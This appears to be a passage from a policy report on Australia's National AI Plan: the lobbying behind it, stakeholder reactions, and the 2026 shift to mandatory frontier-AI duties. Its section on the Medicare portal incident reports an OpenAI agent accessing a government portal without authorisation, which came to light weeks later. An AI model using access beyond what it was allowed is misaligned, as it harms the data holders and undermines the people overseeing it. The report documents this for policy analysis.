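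Many others had asked for the same thing. The Productivity Commission had advised against a standalone act in 2024, and the Business Council of Australia called the Commission's later proposals a "sensible middle ground approach", techpartner.news reported. Hawke said in *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions* that the opposition had also been warning against an act for months, and that the plan "sensibly avoids" one.

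Support also came from outside business and party politics. The corporate regulator, ASIC, told the department in October 2024 that either option based on existing laws would make regulators' responsibilities clearer than an act would, although it accepted that an act might regulate the AI supply chain more efficiently. In September 2025 the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research group, recommended a targeted gap analysis and a preference for technology-neutral law. However, ASIC was commenting on how to make the guardrails binding, so its advice helps explain the lack of an act but not the decision to have no guardrails, which more closely matches the Commission's call for a pause.

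Ministers may also have agreed with the Tech Council before it lobbied them. Chalmers wanted higher productivity and Ayres wanted to strengthen existing regulators, and either aim could have led to much the same plan without lobbying.

Requests that ministers had reasons to resist are a better test of influence. The closest example is the copyright exemption, which the government refused. That was a hard test, though, because the exemption required a change in the law and set the Tech Council against media companies and artists. A group can be refused a request like that and still influence less visible decisions.

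The plan cites the Tech Council once, for an estimate that AI triage, combined with the national screening program, could raise the share of lung cancers found at stage 1 from 16 to 64 per cent. Officials evidently read the council's research, but the citation does not concern regulation.

### How business and unions responded

Damian Kassabgi, the Tech Council's chief executive, expected "key practical outcomes" from the plan, according to Capital Brief's *National AI plan has 'a lot of detail to be worked out'*. He praised a skills partnership, faster work on the data centre principles and the AI Accelerator. He also welcomed changes to a financial rule that would encourage superannuation funds to invest in start-ups, and priority access to the National Reconstruction Fund for younger AI companies. The plan's text includes neither of the last two measures, so he may have been relying on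 other announcements or conversations with the government.

Kassabgi also welcomed "clarity on copyright settings", even though the council's biggest request of the year, on copyright, had been refused. In the parts of his statement that Capital Brief reported, he did not mention the guardrails or the absence of an AI act. This fits the council's public focus on copyright and investment that year. A lobby group also has little to gain from publicly welcoming the end of safeguards it once said it supported.

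Other industry responses were positive. Microsoft called the approach "positive yet pragmatic", and the Australian Industry Group's *The pragmatic and impactful National AI Plan should help drive productivity* described the institute as a "dynamic safety net". DIGI, the digital platforms' lobby group, welcomed the clarity. The Business Council called the plan an "important step forward" but worried about its workplace promises and wanted a gap analysis of existing protections before ministers considered any new workplace rules.

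The ACTU said it was encouraged by the plan's promise to put workers first, which had worried employers. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported that it also urged the government to use existing laws to hold large technology companies to account. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, said that workers' rights and jobs were "under threat right now". The ACTU did not get the law on worker agreements that it had wanted in August, but it got a promise of consultation and a review of workplace rules. Hawke's complaint that the plan was an early Christmas present for the unions exaggerates these gains, but technology companies were not the only group the government was trying to satisfy.

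### The critics' case

Digital Rights Watch made the bluntest accusation, saying in its *Media Release* (2025) that the plan "folds to Big Tech". It welcomed parts of the plan, including the promises on privacy reform and worker participation, but regarded them as aspirations rather than firm commitments. It mainly argued that AI is already causing harm, through biased health systems, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicide, so waiting for gaps to emerge would leave people exposed. Tom Sulston, its head of policy, called testing, risk management and transparency "basic demands of any technology company".

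The government could reply that it had already acted on some of these harms, notably by making it a crime to share sexual deepfakes. This reply is weaker for biased health systems, because the bias may go unnoticed unless someone has a duty to test for it. The guardrails would have created that duty for high-risk systems.

Three law academics, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), offered a different explanation in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*. They called the decision a "major reversal" but thought it made sense if the plan's primary goal was to attract data centres. The plan offers some support for this, since the government wrote that it should give global investors "confidence and certainty". But Ayres denied that reassuring investors was the main reason for the soft approach, and a general statement about certainty does not show that investors asked ministers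 to drop the guardrails.

Goldenfein and colleagues also said that the decision was out of step with public opinion, because more than 75 per cent of Australians want AI regulation. But wanting regulation does not necessarily mean wanting a standalone act, and ministers maintain that existing laws already regulate AI. It is harder to answer the academics' point that the government was relying on existing laws while reforms to privacy, consumer protection and automated decision-making were incomplete. They argued that a clear plan for finishing those reforms would have strengthened the government's case.

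David Shoebridge, the Greens' digital rights spokesperson, attacked the same reliance on existing laws, rejecting "glib assurances" that they were "up to the task", according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*. Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed* reported that he also called the institute a "toothless tiger" and accused Labor of choosing "corporate profits over community rights". "Toothless tiger" is a fair description of the institute's legal powers, though existing regulators can still act on its advice.

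A commentator for the Lowy Institute, the think tank where Ayres launched the plan, was more concerned with risks that cross the boundaries between laws. A single AI system might raise privacy, competition, employment and national security problems at once, and no existing regulator covers all of them. The commentator therefore called reliance on older legislation "a structural gamble" that could lead to "regulatory upheaval later". The government's partial answer is to have the AI Safety Institute coordinate regulators, but the institute can't make them act together.

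The UTS Human Technology Institute's *Australia's National AI Plan* (2025) took a more favourable view. It agreed with the plan's emphasis on workers and communities, and said success would depend on how quickly the government kept its promises. That was consistent with the institute's earlier preference for reforming existing laws first.

### Who received the credit or blame

The critics mostly blamed large technology companies or business in general. Digital Rights Watch, Electronic Frontiers Australia, and Goldenfein and colleagues did not name the Tech Council, and neither did Shoebridge in his reported comments. John Pane, the chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, compared the plan with the light-touch privacy principles of 2000. He blamed the failure of those principles partly on "fear mongering from both Big Tech and Big Business interests".

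Accounts of the copyright debate do name the Tech Council. Rountree and colleagues wrote that the Productivity Commission's proposed exemption "echoed the ask" of Farquhar, the council's chair. The wording is cautious, since an echo may reflect agreement rather than influence. The government rejected the exemption anyway.

Information Age instead said that the change on AI law followed the Commission's advice. Shoebridge had already joined the two explanations in August, when he accused the Commission of using optimistic financial projections to avoid proper AI rules in the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025). The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI the right way*, however, argued for strengthening existing rules wherever AI exposed gaps.

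### The government's reply

Ayres rejected the idea that the government had traded safety for investment. He told Ferguson the plan was "the safest option for Australia", because existing laws applied to AI and the institute would help ministers find new risks. He said leaving enforcement with existing regulators avoided duplication and confusion over who was responsible. He added that if the regulators needed more powers, "they'll get them from this government".

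Ferguson pointed out that the government had not always thought this approach safe enough. Ayres replied that the government had worked its way "through a process", that the technology was evolving, and that ministers were watching how other governments responded. These are reasons to keep reviewing a policy, but he cited no evidence that the legal gaps found in 2024 had closed.

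## The turn to mandatory rules for frontier AI in 2026

Ministers kept to the plan's approach for about seven months. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) told a Senate committee that it would keep people safe partly through "ongoing review and adaptation of laws". In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised binding rules for large data centres, and in November he promised binding rules for frontier AI developers.

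### The July announcements

Albanese announced the first change in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. The New Daily (2026) reported that he declared an end to the government's case-by-case approach to AI and promised to legislate mandatory standards by early 2027. He also set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its tasks include designing the standards and helping to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the department's *Office of AI*. The same officials would therefore write rules for AI companies and try to attract their investment.

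The Australian Standards for AI at first dealt mostly with electricity and water. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised in *AI in Australia's interests* that large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut consumption when the grid needs it, and use water efficiently. In April, officials had described similar principles as voluntary. Albanese said in *Press conference* that state and territory leaders had since agreed to work on the new laws, which the federal government would legislate early in 2027.

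Albanese was more cautious about regulating AI models themselves. Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* quoted him saying that the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because that could cost Australia investment. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the speech a "significant policy pivot". The ADM+S Centre, a university research centre on automated decision-making, instead saw a decision against hard regulation such as mandatory guardrails. That view understates the data centre rules, which would be law, but it is consistent with the ministers' July release, which contained no duty for developers to test their models.

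Copyright remained unresolved. Albanese said that anything less than artists keeping control of their work would be "theft". White & Case's *Australian AI Update* noted that the government still ruled out a text and data mining exemption. Ministers had yet to decide whether creators needed new legislation and, if so, what kind, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In September the government opened another consultation by publishing the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), a paper on AI training and large data centres.

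Five days after the speech, six ministers, including Wells and Rishworth, published a list of AI consumer safety priorities. The list included a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to design their products for safety and deal with likely dangers in advance. Gadens explained in *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* that the existing Online Safety Act instead relies on users' complaints. The duty of care was closer to the 2024 guardrails than anything in the plan, because it would apply before anyone was harmed.

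The other four priorities were less definite. Carolino's (2026) *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* sets them out and names the minister responsible for each. Ministers would consult on a second round of privacy reform, work on AI safety with unions and employers, and develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. They would also assess whether consumer law dealt with risks such as surveillance pricing, in which a retailer uses data about shoppers to set prices. IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* welcomed the renewed energy but questioned whether the measures formed a coherent plan.

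Most responses to the speech combined support with demands for detail. In *Australia is changing course on AI*, a report for the public broadcaster SBS, Kuang wrote that the speech followed months of pressure from the technology industry and from people worried about AI's economic effects, but did not name the Tech Council. David Shoebridge of the Greens objected that the Office of AI would have no statutory powers, while the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said it would create "more bureaucracy".

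### The Medicare portal incident

Albanese opened the speech, published as the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, by praising Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not yet know that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had entered a Medicare statistics portal without authorisation on 18 June. The portal was public-facing, and the information the agent took has since become public, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story on the website of the American network ABC News. Albanese later called the direct implications of the breach "minor".

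His main complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was about the delay. OpenAI learned of the access in August, but Services Australia, the agency that delivers Medicare, did not hear about it until 10 September. The ACTU attributed these dates to the prime minister, according to *ACTU calls for AI rules after OpenAI agent hits Medicare* (Lagonsin, 2026). OpenAI sent its notice to a generic public inbox.

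Based on those dates, OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice the access and then between ten days and six weeks to tell the government. A duty to report incidents rapidly would have shortened only the delay in telling the government. Developers would have to monitor their agents more closely to notice such access sooner.

OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and its slow response. In November it was still unclear whether the access had broken any Australian law. That was awkward for ministers, who had defended the plan by saying existing laws already applied to AI.

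The government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The reviewers asked it to consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. They also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. The recommendation was only to consider options, so ministers have not committed to creating these offences. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government had not released the full review, and that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

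White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described the new rules as the government's response to the breach. This explains the frontier AI duties well, since several of them match what went wrong, but it can't explain the change of direction in July, because ministers learned of the breach only in September.

### The November proposal

On 10 November Albanese said the planned AI standards legislation would also cover frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce their duties. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks from their models, and notify the government of incidents. They would also have to allow independent assessments, publish and maintain safety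 and security frameworks, and adapt as the standards change.

The AI Safety Institute, which the plan had made an adviser, would carry out the assessments, and the new regulator would impose penalties. The institute would remain in the industry department, whose minister also promotes AI investment, so its independence from that promotion would matter more than when it only gave advice.

The government left open several details that would determine how strict the rules are. It promised "significant penalties" without giving amounts, and said companies must report "rapidly". Its definition of frontier AI, as ABC News reported it, depends on which models are most advanced at the time, so the group of companies covered could change every few months. According to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, the rules would apply to companies "developing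 and operating" such models. It is unclear whether that includes a company that runs another developer's openly released model on its own servers.

The duties and the regulator were still proposals in late November, although some news reports said the duties were already law or the regulator already existed. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. On 21 November, Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, still expected the legislation in early 2027.

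### Comparison with the 2024 guardrails

The November proposal would put a few companies under closer supervision and leave most businesses that use AI with no new duties.

| | 2024 guardrails | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI and general-purpose models | Companies developing and operating frontier models in Australia |
| What triggers a duty | A high-risk use, or a model that people can adapt to many tasks | A model among the most advanced of its time, whatever its use |
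| What companies must do | Manage risks, test, keep records, ensure human oversight, inform users, let people challenge outcomes, and show compliance | Secure models, manage major risks, report incidents, allow independent assessment, and publish safety frameworks |
| Who enforces | Undecided: existing regulators or a new AI regulator | A dedicated regulator, with assessments by the AI Safety Institute |

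Under the guardrails, an ordinary software firm would have had to test the CV scanner described in the 2024 proposals paper for bias, and an employer would have had to tell applicants about it. The November proposal would require neither. If the scanner ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to manage major risks, but a rejected applicant would gain no new right to a review.

The November proposal would require frontier developers to report serious failures to the government. This goes further than the 2024 example, in which the employer would have reported them to the scanner's developer. The proposal's narrower scope also addresses Good Ancestors' objection to a single set of guardrails for every model and company.

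The reasons ministers gave had changed too. Husic, then the industry minister, presented the guardrails as a response to Australians who wanted "stronger protections on AI" (Minister for Industry and Science, 2024). Albanese also spoke of public trust, but put more weight on cybersecurity and national security. This change may help explain why the rules now apply to the developers of powerful models and not to everyday decisions about jobs.

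### What remains of the December 2025 approach

Much of the plan's approach survives outside frontier AI and data centres. Existing laws and regulators still cover AI in hiring, lending and health care, and the government has not revived the ten guardrails. Those laws are being reformed separately, and new privacy rules from a 2024 act are due to take effect on 10 December 2026. The government has also not reversed its refusal to create a text and data mining exemption.

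Ministers can argue that the frontier rules are consistent with the plan. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), promised to "introduce targeted laws where needed", and rules for a handful of developers fit that description. *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Clayton Utz, also described the July announcement as building on the plan. But the plan left enforcement with existing regulators, an arrangement Ayres defended in December, and a new regulator with its own penalties clearly departs from it.

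### The Tech Council and other responses

In February 2026 Lucinda Longcroft, the Tech Council's director of policy and government affairs, called for regulatory clarity to encourage investment, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Tech Council of Australia Calls for Greater AI Consultation* (2026). The council also wanted the government to work more closely with industry on AI's effects on jobs and productivity. No public response from the Tech Council to the July speech or the November proposal has come to light. It may have commented on its own website or in private, so the lack of press coverage is not evidence that it accepted the new regulator.

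The Tech Council had earlier objected that a single regulator would be costly and would isolate expertise. These objections apply only partly to the November proposal. A regulator for a few frontier developers should cost less than one for the whole economy. The concern about isolated expertise is harder to dismiss, because privacy, health and consumer regulators will deal with the same models in their own fields. Among the council's members, Google and Microsoft could have new duties if their models count as frontier AI, while most members that build products on other companies' models probably would not.

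Other business groups were cautiously positive in July. Bran Black, the Business Council's chief executive, called the announcement "pleasing", according to techpartner.news' *Industry cautiously supportive of govt's new Office of AI*. In *AI opportunity significant, but detail will be critical* (2026), the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry saw a real chance to attract investment but wanted much more detail.

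Some technology executives thought clearer rules would help them. Jonathan Reeve of Eagle Eye, a retail marketing software company, said many businesses were ready to use AI but "boards are still asking what the rules are", according to *Australia's tech leaders back Albanese's AI strategy* (Tarre, 2026). The Productivity Commission, by contrast, was concerned that the prospect of heavy regulation deters investors. Both could be true, since a company may welcome clear rules that mostly bind its suppliers but oppose rules for its own products.

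In November OpenAI said it would work with the government to draft the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the standards would improve security but that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. According to So, she wanted to "attract training compute to Australia" and named copyright licensing as the main barrier. The Tech Council had made a similar case for its exemption in 2025. The Australian Computer Society asked who would run the independent tests and how the government would know the testers were competent.

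The ACTU was the most enthusiastic. In *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, it said the Medicare breach proved that AI companies could not regulate themselves, and that such protections must be a precondition for training frontier models in Australia. It got the regulator and faster incident reporting, but the six duties do not include the mandatory licensing unions had sought in October. The ACTU also cited 850 job cuts that Qantas announced the same day as it expanded its use of AI. Rules for frontier developers would do little about those cuts, so the unions still depend on workplace law and the consultation the plan promised them.
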